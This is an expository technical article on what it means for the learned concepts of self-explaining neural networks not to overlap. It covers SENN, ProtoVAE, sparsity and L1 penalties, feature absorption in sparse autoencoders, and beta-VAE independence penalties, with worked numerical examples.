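# Diversity of basis concepts in self-explaining neural networks

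## What it means for concepts not to overlap

A self-explaining neural network computes its prediction from a small set of learned concepts, using a rule simple enough for a person to follow. The concepts and their weights are the explanation. A network that identifies birds in photographs might use concepts such as a hooked beak or a red belly, and output how strongly each one is present and how much it counted toward the prediction. The explanation is only useful if the concepts are distinct. If three of five concepts are the same red belly, the list contains less information than it seems to, and the weights on those three can be close to meaningless. Researchers call the requirement that concepts be few and not overlap *diversity*, but they have never quite settled what "overlap" means.

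### From linear regression to concepts

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, built this class of models up from linear regression, which predicts a number from inputs x₁, …, xₙ by the formula

f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ.

People can interpret a linear model because each input is a measured quantity, each coefficient θᵢ gives the size and sign of that input's contribution, and the contributions add up, so one can consider each separately. However, the model is rigid because it applies the same coefficients to every case.

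Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola let the coefficients depend on the input, with a deep network computing θ(x) for each x. If θ(x) can change arbitrarily, the model is as powerful as any deep network and just as opaque. They therefore require the coefficients to vary slowly, so that near any given input the model behaves like a linear one. Varying-coefficient models in statistics are closely related, as Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) point out in *Interpretability and Explainability*.

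Then they replace the raw inputs. A single pixel means nothing to a person looking at a bird, so a function h turns the photograph into k numbers h₁(x), …, hₖ(x), each giving the degree to which some feature is present. These are the basis concepts, and the prediction becomes

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x).

The weight θᵢ(x) is the relevance score of concept i, and the explanation of a prediction is the set of pairs (hᵢ(x), θᵢ(x)). The concepts may be hand-built filters, distances to stored examples, or quantities that the network learns. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) uses the same product of concepts and relevance scores, with one row of scores for each class.

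A self-explaining network computes its prediction from the same pairs it gives as its explanation, so setting θᵢ to zero removes concept i from the sum. The usual alternative is to train a network for accuracy alone and explain it afterwards, for instance by fitting a simple model to its behaviour around one prediction. The simple model only approximates the network and may misdescribe it.

This guarantee covers the arithmetic and nothing else. It would hold equally well if every hᵢ were gibberish. So Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola put three requirements on the concepts, as a reasonable minimum for a problem they call ill-defined:

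- **Fidelity**: the concepts together should keep the relevant information in the input (later authors use the word in other senses).
- **Diversity**: an input should be representable with few, non-overlapping concepts.
- **Grounding**: each concept should have a meaning that a person can grasp at once.

Diversity requires concepts to be few and non-overlapping, and a set of concepts can meet either requirement without the other. The pixels of a photograph don't overlap, but there are too many of them to serve as an explanation. Two copies of the concept "red belly" are few, but they overlap completely. "Few" could mean few concepts overall or few for each input, but the concepts can be counted either way, whereas overlap is harder to assess.

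### What a duplicate does to an explanation

Suppose two concepts in a bird classifier have become identical, h₁ = h₂ = h, both measuring how red the plumage is, and suppose the score for "cardinal" is 2h. Many pairs of weights give that score:

| Weights (θ₁, θ₂) | Score | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2h | Only the first concept matters |
| (1, 1) | 2h | Both matter equally |
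| (5, −3) | 2h | The first is strong evidence for a cardinal, the second is evidence against |

Any two weights that sum to 2 give the same prediction on every photograph, so collecting more photographs cannot distinguish one pair from another. The last row is the most misleading because it shows the reader evidence against the cardinal where none exists.

Each of these explanations is faithful in the narrow sense that the network did use the weights it reports. Deleting the second concept from the network with weights (5, −3) would raise its score from 2h to 5h, as the weight of −3 implies, while the same deletion would leave the (2, 0) network's score at 2h. A removal test therefore confirms whichever explanation the network learned.

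Requiring the coefficients to vary slowly does not determine their individual values either. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola enforce this requirement by penalising the gap between the gradient of f and the sum of the concepts' gradients weighted by their coefficients. With duplicate concepts, that sum is (θ₁ + θ₂)∇h, which depends only on the total of the coefficients, so the penalty is zero for all three rows of the table. If the concepts' gradients were linearly independent, a zero penalty would determine the coefficients uniquely.

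The relevance scores θ can be ambiguous even when no two concepts are copies. Let h₁ be the amount of dark plumage on the wing, h₂ the amount on the tail, and h₃ = h₁ + h₂ the amount on both. Adding any number to θ₁ and θ₂ and subtracting it from θ₃ leaves every prediction unchanged. If wing and tail vary independently and by the same amount, each correlates with the total at only about 0.71, so a pairwise check for copies would miss the problem.

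Statisticians encountered this problem earlier in additive models, which sum a separate function of each input variable. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, describe the general case: whenever some combination of the terms adds up to zero, adding that combination to a fitted model gives another model with the same predictions. In one of their experiments, the target equalled the first input and the second input was an exact copy of it. Without a penalty on correlation between the terms, the model spread its prediction over both inputs. With the penalty, it used only one, and the choice between them was arbitrary. They also fitted a time series with a daily and a weekly component. When the model was flexible enough, the two components developed rapid oscillations that cancelled each other out, an unplanned instance of the (5, −3) case.

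Removing the redundancy makes an explanation readable, but not unique. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) generated data in which three of seven inputs directly drive the outcome. A model with exactly those three inputs had a test error of 0.528. When they replaced one of the three with another input from which the original could almost be calculated, the error was 0.539, a difference about the size of the variation between training runs. Both models give short explanations, but they attribute the outcome to different causes.

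### Four readings of overlap

The duplicate concepts above had the same value on every photograph. Concepts in real networks overlap less exactly, and researchers use "overlap" to mean at least four different things.

In many self-explaining networks, a concept is a vector in latent space, the space of internal vectors in which the network represents its inputs. Two concepts overlap if their vectors lie close together or point in nearly the same direction. This might happen with two vectors learned for the cardinal that both respond most to red males seen from the front. Checking for this kind of overlap takes little computation and needs no annotated photographs, but distance and direction can give different results. Two vectors can point in exactly the same direction and still be far apart if one is ten times as long as the other. Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023) faced this problem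 when comparing several networks in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*. A measure based on distance would have been unfair to networks that compare vectors by direction, and a measure based on direction would have been unfair to networks that use distance, so they scored each network with its own similarity function. The scores therefore measure diversity differently for each network, which makes them awkward to use for ranking.

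**Statistical dependence.** Across a collection of photographs, two concepts overlap if knowing one helps you predict the other. Hooked beaks and talons are different parts of a bird, but they overlap because birds of prey have both. Correlation can miss this kind of dependence. Siems and colleagues give the example of a random number Z and its absolute value |Z|, which are uncorrelated although Z completely determines |Z|. The angle of a bird's head, negative to the left and positive to the right, and the amount of turn regardless of side can be related in the same way. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, would detect the link.

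Some of this dependence comes from the birds rather than the network. Hooked beaks and talons tend to occur together, so even perfect detectors for them would tend to activate together. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) therefore uses the true labels as a baseline. Information leaks between concepts when the network's representation of one concept carries more information about another than the first concept's true label does. If Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the true labels and Ĉᵢ is the representation of the first concept, leakage means I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports this kind of leakage in networks that represent each concept by a vector. The vectors for one concept clustered according to the true values of the others, and the leakage grew as training put more weight on predicting the concepts correctly.

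Two concepts can overlap by relying on the same pixels of the input. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows this in ProtoPNet, a network that compares patches of a photograph with learned prototypes. In one case, six of ten prototypes were on nearly identical wing patterns. Lin and Wright add that two prototypes on the same part need not be redundant, since one may capture the wing tip and the other the wing bar, so they measure how many pixels such prototypes share.

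Two concepts can share pixels without that being a fault. A belly's colour and its spots occupy exactly the same place, but a spotted belly can be many colours. Checking for shared pixels also doesn't suit every concept. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2024) defines a concept's local region as the smallest set of input features that suffices to predict it. If a concept depends on the whole image, as a bird's overall proportions might, its region is the whole image and overlaps with every other concept's region.

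Two concepts can overlap by meaning the same thing to a person. The standard test set for these models, CUB-200-2011 (CUB), has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with attributes marked by crowdworkers. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) notes that some crowdworkers might mark a species' belly as red and others as rufous, or reddish-brown. Most readers would call these the same concept, but an ornithologist may disagree, and no computation on the network's vectors can determine who is right.

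### Passing one test and failing another

Two concepts can be similar in meaning to a person but differ in function within a model. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) gives the example of zebra stripes and striped boarfish stripes, which may have very different functions in a model that has to tell the two animals apart. Merging them because they look redundant could remove a distinction that the model needs.

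Closeness in latent space does not guarantee similarity in meaning. *MonoQPM* (2026) cites a demonstration by Baniecki and Biecek in which a prototype-based model represented birds using only prototypes of cars. Even if those prototype vectors were well separated, a reader would learn nothing about birds from them.

Concepts with quite different names can also rely on the same region of an image. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts that people named in advance, then use them to predict the bird's species. They built a version that computes each concept score from one small patch of the photograph, so that they could see which patch was responsible. The scores named for the body, wing and tail used the head as a stand-in. This works because the usual training labels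 assign the same concepts to every photograph of a species, whatever is visible in it, so a model that recognises the species by its head can also predict the tail labels.

A concept's region can mean either where the concept ought to be or where the network finds it. Raman and colleagues test the second meaning by masking regions. If two concepts have separate regions, masking one concept's region should change the prediction of that concept but not of the other. According to Saralajew and colleagues' summary of those results, masking any region changed concept accuracy by at most 3.5 points in two such models on CUB. So small a change is desirable for an irrelevant region, but for the concept's own region it suggests that the evidence came from somewhere else.

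Which reading matters depends on the problem one wants to prevent. In the cardinal example, the weights are arbitrary because the concepts' values are linearly dependent. This needs a statistical remedy, and moving the concepts to different parts of the photograph will not fix it if those parts always vary together. Red and rufous bellies are a different problem, because their weights may be well determined but the reader still gets two entries for what looks like one fact.

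### ProtoVAE's definition

The best-known attempt at a formal definition came four years after the original principle. *ProtoVAE* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2022) calls a self-explaining model diverse if its concepts represent "non-overlapping information in the latent space". Overlap is therefore assessed in the latent space, not in the photograph or by a person, but the definition gives no measure of "information". If it means mutual information, the condition is statistical. The paper's network instead imposes a geometric condition by keeping the prototypes of each class at right angles to each other, which does not make the corresponding concepts statistically independent.

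The definition also sets no threshold for overlap, and requiring exactly zero shared information would rule out any bird classifier with concepts for both hooked beaks and talons. It drops the word "few" and doesn't specify whether the concepts must differ pair by pair or jointly, the distinction that mattered for the dark wing and tail. The same paper's comparison of earlier models lists the 2018 network as diverse and ProtoPNet as not, without measuring overlap in either, so it seems to count a model as diverse if it includes some mechanism meant to produce diversity.

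In 2023, Gautam and colleagues restated the definition and added that concepts that do not overlap in the latent space therefore do not overlap in the input. That inference is hard to defend given the earlier example of cars that stood for birds. In the same paper, they concede that the notion is subjective and find that efforts to make prototypes diverse do not necessarily lead the prototypes to capture more diverse attributes of the data.

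*Pantypes* (Kjærsgaard, Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2024) adopts the definition but argues that it is too weak, because distinct concepts can still cover only a small part of the data. For example, ten different views of adult male cardinals need not overlap, but they leave out the brown females. *ProtoX-AD* (2026), which presents a model for detecting anomalies in time series, still uses the definition almost unchanged. The paper argues that its model meets the requirement because it learns several prototypes per class that capture distinct variations of the signal.

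## Sparsity as the original route to diversity

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tried to keep the concepts of their 2018 network distinct by making them sparse, so that only a few are active on any one input. A network limited to two or three active concepts per photograph should have little room to use two of them for the same red belly. But a sparsity penalty adds up the activity of the concepts without comparing them with each other, and when features tend to occur together, it can make the concepts overlap more.

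### The network and its loss

In a self-explaining neural network (SENN), a concept encoder computes h(x) and a separate relevance network computes θ(x). Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allow any way of combining the products θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) that keeps the contributions separate and preserves their signs, but in their experiments they add the products. With ten classes, θ produces ten weights per concept, and the explanation of a prediction uses the weights for the predicted class.

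Most of the network's capacity is in the relevance network, θ. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the encoder has two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, while the relevance network has five and three. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola chose this so that the model would stay accurate even with trivial concepts such as raw pixels. But if poor concepts barely reduce accuracy, training for accuracy does little to improve them.

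Something else therefore has to shape the concepts, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use an autoencoder. A further network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the input from the k concepts alone, and training penalises the difference between the input x and the reconstruction x̂. All the parts train together on the loss

L_y(f(x), y) + λL_θ(f) + ξL_h(x, x̂).

Here L_y is the classification error, L_θ is the penalty that makes the relevance scores vary slowly, and L_h is the penalty on the concepts. The constants λ and ξ weight the two penalties.

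Reconstruction is meant to provide fidelity. For grounding, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show the reader the training examples that activate each concept most. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper doubted that an autoencoder would produce readable concepts at all. Rewarding a reconstruction for keeping the meaningful features and ignoring noise would require knowing in detail which features are meaningful.

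The paper describes diversity as enforced "through sparsity", but the printed loss has no sparsity term. L_h is a reconstruction penalty that compares x with x̂, yet the appendix calls its weight ξ the "sparsity strength parameter" and sets it to 0.00002. The conference poster by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola has the same mismatch, with "enforce sparsity" next to diversity and "concept reconstruction" under the last term of the loss. Either L_h includes a sparsity penalty that the formula omits, or the network was trained without one.

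Four graduate students, Hussain, Hoenes, Bardarov and a colleague, rebuilt the network from scratch. They worked from the original paper because, by their account, the public code was not an official release and seemed to have a major bug. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks: A Review*, they assume that L_h is the sum of a reconstruction loss and a sparsity loss. The sample settings published with their code give the concept loss a weight of 1 and sparsity a separate weight of 0.00002.

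Both readings make the concept term very small compared with the classification loss, which is about 2.3 for a network that guesses evenly among ten classes. If ξ weights reconstruction and the decoder outputs the same average grey everywhere, the squared error on normalised images is about 1 per pixel. The term then adds 0.00002 to the loss when averaged over pixels, or about 0.016 when summed over the 784 pixels of a digit image. If ξ weights sparsity, five concepts with an activation of 1 add 0.0001. A penalty of that size can still matter late in training, when the solutions are otherwise equally good, but it can't outweigh the other terms.

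Unless something fixes the scale of the concepts, a network can also reduce the usual sparsity penalty, L1, by shrinking the concepts instead of using fewer of them. L1 adds up the absolute values of the activations. If the network divides every concept by ten, multiplies every relevance score by ten, and has the decoder scale the concepts back up, the L1 penalty falls to a tenth of its value. The predictions, the reconstruction and the stability penalty don't change, and exactly as many concepts are active as before.

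### What the experiments measured

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, SENN classified 99.11% of test images correctly with no stability penalty (λ = 0) and 98.7% with the strongest penalty Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tried (λ = 1). The model whose concepts they display scored 99.03%. On CIFAR-10 they report 78.56%, which they consider on par for regularised models of that size. Hussain and colleagues reached similar accuracy on MNIST, but theirs fell significantly more as λ increased. They also struggled to find an example whose explanation made sense.

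High accuracy at λ = 0 is weak evidence about the concepts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe that model as unconstrained and only slightly different from LeNet, an early convolutional network. λ also controls the trade-off between accuracy and stability, and does not directly control whether the concepts overlap. To learn about diversity, one would vary ξ and the number of concepts, but they report no similar comparison for either.

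Besides accuracy, they evaluated three properties of the explanations:

- **Explicitness**, or whether a person can understand an explanation at once, which they judged by looking at examples.
- **Faithfulness**, for which they set each relevance score to zero in turn and checked whether the drop in the predicted class's probability matched the score.
- **Stability**, for which they searched around each input for the point where the relevance scores changed most, relative to the change in the concepts.

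None of these compares one concept with another. Much of the quantitative evidence comes from the tabular datasets, where the concepts were the raw input columns, so the encoder had nothing to learn.

Duplicating a concept even improves the stability measure. When a model has one concept, and that concept changes by Δh and its relevance score by Δθ between two neighbouring inputs, the measure is |Δθ|/|Δh|, where lower is better. Replacing the concept with two identical copies, each with half the relevance score, leaves the predictions unchanged. The length of the vector of score changes falls to |Δθ|/√2 and the length of the vector of concept changes rises to √2|Δh|, so the measure drops by half even though the explanation is longer and more redundant.

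Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show pictures of five concepts for MNIST, a number they kept low to force the network to group digits into broader types. Concept 3 seems to respond to diagonal strokes, mostly in sevens, and concept 4 to stylised twos. These look different, but a stylised two usually contains a diagonal stroke, so the concepts may well share pixels. On CIFAR-10, the concepts mostly reflect dominant colours and simple patterns such as stripes. In one case the network mistook a deer for a ship, and the explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer".

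Top examples are a poor way to spot overlap because two concepts can have different images at the very top of their rankings and agree almost everywhere else. It would be more revealing to construct an input that maximises hᵢ(x) minus the sum of all the other concepts, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola mention but leave for future work. If concepts 1 and 2 are copies, h₁ − h₂ is zero for every input, so the search finds nothing distinctive about either.

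### What an L1 penalty does to overlap

The paper doesn't test whether sparsity would separate the concepts if it were strong enough, but one can work out simple cases by hand. Suppose the decoder is linear, so that it rebuilds an input as h₁d₁ + … + hₖdₖ, where each dᵢ is a vector in the same space as the input and gives the direction that belongs to concept i. Fix the length of every direction at one, which rules out the shrinking trick, and compare sets of concepts that rebuild the input perfectly. (The appendix lists no layers for SENN's decoder. If it is not linear, these cases are only a guide.)

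Reconstruction alone discourages exact copies when concepts are scarce, because a copy takes a place that could have held new information, but it does not discourage near-copies. If r is how red a bird is and c is the size of its crest, the concepts r and r + 0.1c preserve all the information about both, since a decoder can recover c from their difference. When r and c are independent and vary equally, those two concepts correlate at 0.995.

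Sparsity can favour concepts that each represent a single feature. Let u and v be perpendicular unit vectors, u for red plumage and v for a crest, and suppose each photograph shows exactly one of these features at strength 1. With u and v as the concepts, the L1 penalty is 1 per photograph. The mixed concepts (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2 reconstruct every photograph equally well, but each photograph needs both of them at magnitude 0.71, for a penalty of 1.41. L1 therefore favours the unmixed pair. This is the main argument for sparsity, and it depends on the features rarely appearing together.

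Suppose two concepts have the same direction d, and reconstructing a photograph requires a total activation of 6 along it. The network can split this as 6 and 0, 3 and 3, or 1 and 5. The L1 penalty is 6 in each case, so it creates no pressure to remove the duplicate. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) claims instead that L1 suppresses a redundant copy because the copy adds to the penalty without improving the reconstruction. That is true of a copy that doesn't contribute to the reconstruction. If both copies contribute, switching one off means raising the other by the same amount, which leaves the total penalty unchanged.

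A limit on the number of active concepts would work better than L1, since it favours activations of 6 and 0 over 3 and 3. But duplicates can also be active on different photographs. One "red belly" concept might respond to birds seen from the front and another to birds seen from the side. Only one of them is then active on any photograph, so neither L1 nor a limit on the count would penalise the duplication.

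Features that occur together cause more trouble. A photograph of a red bird with a crest is u + v. Using both concepts costs 2, whereas a single merged concept (u + v)/√2 with an activation of 1.41 costs 1.41. Suppose that in some collection every crested bird is red, as cardinals are, but some red birds have no crest. The network needs the concept "red" for the birds without crests, so it keeps u. The other concept is free to tilt away from "crest" and toward "red". For a red, crested bird, the tilt has the following effect:

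| Tilt of the second concept toward "red" | Activation of "red" | Activation of the second concept | L1 penalty | Cosine between the two concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (pure "crest") | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 15° | 0.73 | 1.04 | 1.77 | 0.26 |
| 30° | 0.42 | 1.15 | 1.58 | 0.50 |
| 45° (merged) | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The reconstruction is perfect in every row, and the penalty for red birds without crests is always 1. The overall penalty falls steadily as the concepts become more alike, so training would move away from the clean pair in the top row even if it started there. A limit on the number of active concepts doesn't favor a partial tilt, but it does favor the full merger, which needs one active concept instead of two.

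The bottom row can mislead the reader. On a bright red cardinal, the concept "red" has an activation of zero, so it contributes nothing to the prediction, whatever its relevance score. Someone who had learned what the concept means from red birds without crests would conclude that the cardinal's colour played no part. The explanation is faithful to the arithmetic, but the list doesn't show that the other concept now includes redness.

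The features don't have to occur together every time. If activations can be negative, a small tilt reduces the penalty for each red, crested bird by about as much as it raises the penalty for each crested bird of another colour. The tilt therefore lowers the average penalty when more than half of the crested birds are red. Hooked beaks and talons would easily meet the equivalent condition. An L1 penalty can make the concepts' directions overlap because the features often occur together, even though a network with separate detectors for beaks and talons need not have that overlap.

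Hussain and colleagues came to a similar view of SENN from experience. They write that sparsity lets a few concepts represent an input but doesn't really guarantee that the concepts won't overlap. For example, one concept for digits might mix thickness with roundness. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, another student project, also notes that autoencoders do not guarantee disentangled concepts. Both groups replaced SENN's autoencoder with a variational one.

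### Feature absorption in sparse autoencoders

The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from language models. Researchers train sparse autoencoders on a language model's internal vectors to break each vector into a sum of a few learned directions, called latents. These autoencoders explain a finished model and have no part in its predictions, whereas SENN makes its predictions from its concepts. They also tend to have tens of thousands of latents, while SENN has a handful of concepts. But they combine reconstruction with sparsity as SENN was supposed to, and at a scale where researchers can measure the results.

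*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) began with artificial data made from four features at right angles, one appearing in 25% of the inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features appeared independently, an autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered all four perfectly. When one of the rare features appeared only with the common one, its latent pointed along the sum of the two, and the common feature's latent switched off whenever the rare feature was present. This is the case in the bottom row of the table. The independent case also fits the calculation, because the common feature was present in only a quarter of the inputs that contained the rare one.

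They called this *feature absorption* and found it in a real model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. One latent looked like a detector for words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short", where a separate latent for that word was active. The "short" latent's direction contained only about a fifth as much of "starts with S" as the main latent's, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. To check that the model used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part from the "short" latent. Deleting the latent then no longer significantly affected how the model spelled the word.

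Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in sparser autoencoders. If sparsity kept concepts distinct, increasing it should have reduced absorption. Sparser autoencoders also split features more often, for example into one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for lowercase l. Chanin and colleagues don't consider splitting a fault in itself, since a reader can still identify both parts and may even prefer them. Absorption is worse because the reader can't see the exceptions. Their measure probably understates absorption, as it misses cases where the main latent is weakened but still active. The middle rows of the table show these cases, and *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, added a way to detect them.

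*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result behind the worked example: for equally good reconstructions, an L1 penalty is always lower when one latent takes over part of another's feature. It traces both absorption and splitting to penalties computed separately for each input. Such a penalty doesn't require the network to represent a feature with the same latent every time, so duplicate latents can represent the same feature on different inputs.

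Several groups have responded by adding a penalty that compares latents with one another. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalise pairs of latents whose directions have a high cosine similarity. They report 65% less absorption and 9% more distinct features than with ordinary sparse autoencoders. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) trains an autoencoder that permits only a fixed number of active latents and also penalises the inner products between their directions. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses a related penalty to discourage, for instance, several latents for "dog".

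Jin and colleagues' own penalty targets similar latents that activate on different inputs. They pair each latent with the one closest to it in direction, treat each latent's activations across a batch of inputs as a vector, and add the lengths of the two vectors. Suppose four inputs each need a total activation of 1. If one latent handles all four, its vector has length 2. If two latents handle two inputs each, their vectors have length 1.41, for a total of 2.83. The L1 penalty is 4 in both cases. Two copies that share every input equally would still total 2, so the sum alone doesn't discourage them. But Jin and colleagues multiply it by the squared cosine between the two directions, which also pushes similar latents apart.

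On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents, this reduced absorption and splitting more than OrtSAE did, without harming reconstruction. Jin and colleagues prove that the method works under a condition that held in 88.1% of the absorption cases they checked. When they applied the penalty to all pairs of latents, absorption fell sharply, but reconstruction became much worse and the latents became more similar to each other. They also warn that the method may suppress legitimate distinctions between features whose directions are moderately close.

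*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an autoencoder with fewer latents than true features merges correlated features, and that the merging gets worse as the autoencoder gets narrower. The reconstruction loss causes this, so weakening the sparsity penalty would not fix it. SENN's five concepts are very few for all the variation in handwritten digits. The requirement that concepts be few, which is half of the diversity principle, may therefore work against the requirement that each concept stand for one thing.

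## Making concepts statistically independent

Concepts can also be kept distinct by making them statistically independent, so that the value of one gives no information about the value of another. Unlike L1, a penalty on dependence compares concepts across the whole collection of photographs, so it can detect two copies of "red belly". Both student groups put a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with such a penalty, into SENN.

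### The β-VAE objective

An ordinary autoencoder turns an image into a single point in latent space. A variational autoencoder (VAE) turns it into a small cloud. For each latent variable zᵢ, the encoder outputs a mean μᵢ and a spread σᵢ, then draws zᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. The decoder has to rebuild the image from these noisy values. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, train the two networks to maximise

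E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards reconstruction and is the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original image x, averaged over the noise. In the second term, q(z|x) is the cloud for image x, and p(z) is the prior, a fixed target in which the latent variables are independent and standard normal. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the cloud is from the prior. Here it equals the sum over the latents of ½(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − ln σᵢ² − 1). With β = 1, the objective is that of an ordinary VAE.

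The divergence is zero only if every image has μᵢ = 0 and σᵢ = 1, and then the latents carry no information about the image. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, describe each latent as a noisy channel. To send more information through it, the encoder must move the means apart or reduce the noise, and both raise the penalty. If a latent has variance 1 over the whole collection, as the prior requires, and the same noise level σ for every image, its average penalty is −ln σ, which is 0.69 nats at σ = 0.5 and 2.30 nats at σ = 0.1 (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Raising β from 1 to 4 quadruples the weighted penalty for the same precision, so training produces noisier latents and worse reconstructions.

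The push towards independence comes from a different part of the same penalty. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, show that the divergence, averaged over the training images, is the sum of three terms:

- the mutual information between the image and its latents,
- the *total correlation*, KL(q(z) ‖ ∏q(zᵢ)), where q(z) is the distribution of the latents over all images together,
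- the distance of each latent's own distribution from a standard normal.

The total correlation is zero exactly when the latents are independent. Since β multiplies the whole sum, raising it to penalise dependence more heavily also penalises information about the image. Kim and Mnih's *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) splits the sum into just two terms, the mutual information and the distance between q(z) and the prior. Chen and colleagues' variant, β-TCVAE, multiplies only the total correlation by β. On artificial shapes and faces, it both separated the factors and modelled the data better than β-VAE.

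This penalty does discourage duplicates. Suppose the encoder copies one normally distributed feature into two latents, each with total variance 1 and noise variance 0.1. Their combined penalty is 2.30 nats. A single latent with total variance 1 and noise variance 1/19 would give the decoder as much information about the feature with a penalty of 1.47 nats. The 0.83-nat difference is the total correlation between the two copies. Burgess and colleagues saw a similar effect in images of a blob that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread the two coordinates over four latents, whereas a β-VAE with β = 150 used two.

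### What a larger β gains and loses

Researchers call a representation *disentangled* if each latent responds to a single underlying factor, such as size or position, and hardly at all to the others. To measure this, Higgins and colleagues generated 737,280 images of hearts, ovals and squares at different positions, sizes and angles. They took pairs of images that shared one factor and differed in the rest, and trained a linear classifier to identify the shared factor from the average differences between the pairs' latents. If one latent encodes only size, it barely changes between two images of the same size, which makes size easy to identify as the shared factor.

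β-VAE with β = 4 scored 99.23%, against 61.58% for an ordinary VAE. Independent component analysis, a classical method for finding independent components, scored only 42.03%, slightly below the 45.75% for raw pixels. Higgins and colleagues warn that independent latents need not be disentangled, because they need not line up with the factors that generated the images.

The higher score often came with blurrier reconstructions, and some factors disappeared, particularly those that change few pixels. Burgess and colleagues traced the order in which factors appear by training a simplified model and slowly raising the amount of information it could transmit. Below 5 nats it encoded only position. Size began to appear at around 6 nats, and the reconstructions showed the correct shape at 15.4 nats and the correct rotation at 23.8. This order is worrying for a bird classifier, because a thin ring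 around the eye covers very few pixels but may determine the species. The classification loss in a self-explaining network can preserve such details, but only if it outweighs the penalty.

Too large a β also undoes the separation. Once the latents can carry less information than the factors require, the network has to mix factors. Higgins and colleagues found that disentanglement rises and then falls as β grows, with a peak that depends on the data and the architecture. They recommend finding the best β with a small set of labelled factors or, without labels, by looking at how each latent changes the image. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) still calls the best β practically intractable to obtain.

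### Two reworkings of SENN

Hussain and colleagues rebuilt SENN. Their version correctly classified 98.9% of test digits and 80.9% of cases in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, according to the summary published with their code. They consider both datasets too simple to show that SENN can match the best networks that don't explain themselves.

Hussain and colleagues then replaced the autoencoder with a β-VAE, left the rest of the network alone, and called the result DiSENN, for disentangled SENN. Each concept's value is the mean μᵢ, without the noise. DiSENN also presents its concepts differently. They consider SENN's top examples arbitrary, since one could equally show the images that activate a concept least. DiSENN instead varies one of an image's concept values while holding the others fixed, and decodes each result into a picture. In one example, the first row of pictures shows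 a digit getting wider and the second shows it tilting.

The prior is centred at zero, so concept values can now be positive or negative. A concept with a positive relevance score θᵢ counts against a class when its value hᵢ is negative, so the reader has to look at the product θᵢhᵢ to see which way the concept counted.

Hussain and colleagues assessed DiSENN by inspecting its explanations. In the explanation of a seven, the second concept ranged from a round blob through a seven to a diagonal stroke, and it counted as evidence for "seven" and against "five". But the first two concepts still visibly overlapped. The researchers concluded that the new encoder reduced the problem but did not solve it, and they suggested testing the design on images whose true factors are known.

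One possible reason for the overlap is that the β-VAE penalty applies to the noisy samples zᵢ, while DiSENN predicts from the means. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, compared the two across several related methods. As they strengthened the penalty, the total correlation of the samples generally fell, but that of the means generally rose. This can happen because a larger β encourages noisier latents, and the noise hides duplication in the means. If two latents have identical means but noise makes up 0.9 of each one's total variance of 1, their samples correlate at only 0.1 and their total correlation is 0.005 nats, so the duplication incurs almost no penalty.

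DIP-VAE-I was the exception in Locatello and colleagues' comparison. It directly penalises covariance between the means, so it looks like a better match for a self-explaining network that predicts from means, though it would still miss nonlinear dependence.

The second student project, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, argues that an autoencoder alone guarantees none of the three requirements. Its latent space may have gaps and jumps, so that small changes in a concept produce unreadable pictures, which harms grounding. Its code may contain information irrelevant to the prediction, which the students count against fidelity. This is a stricter notion of fidelity than the original, which a code can satisfy even if it keeps much irrelevant information. Diversity requires disentangled concepts, and nothing in an autoencoder ensures them.

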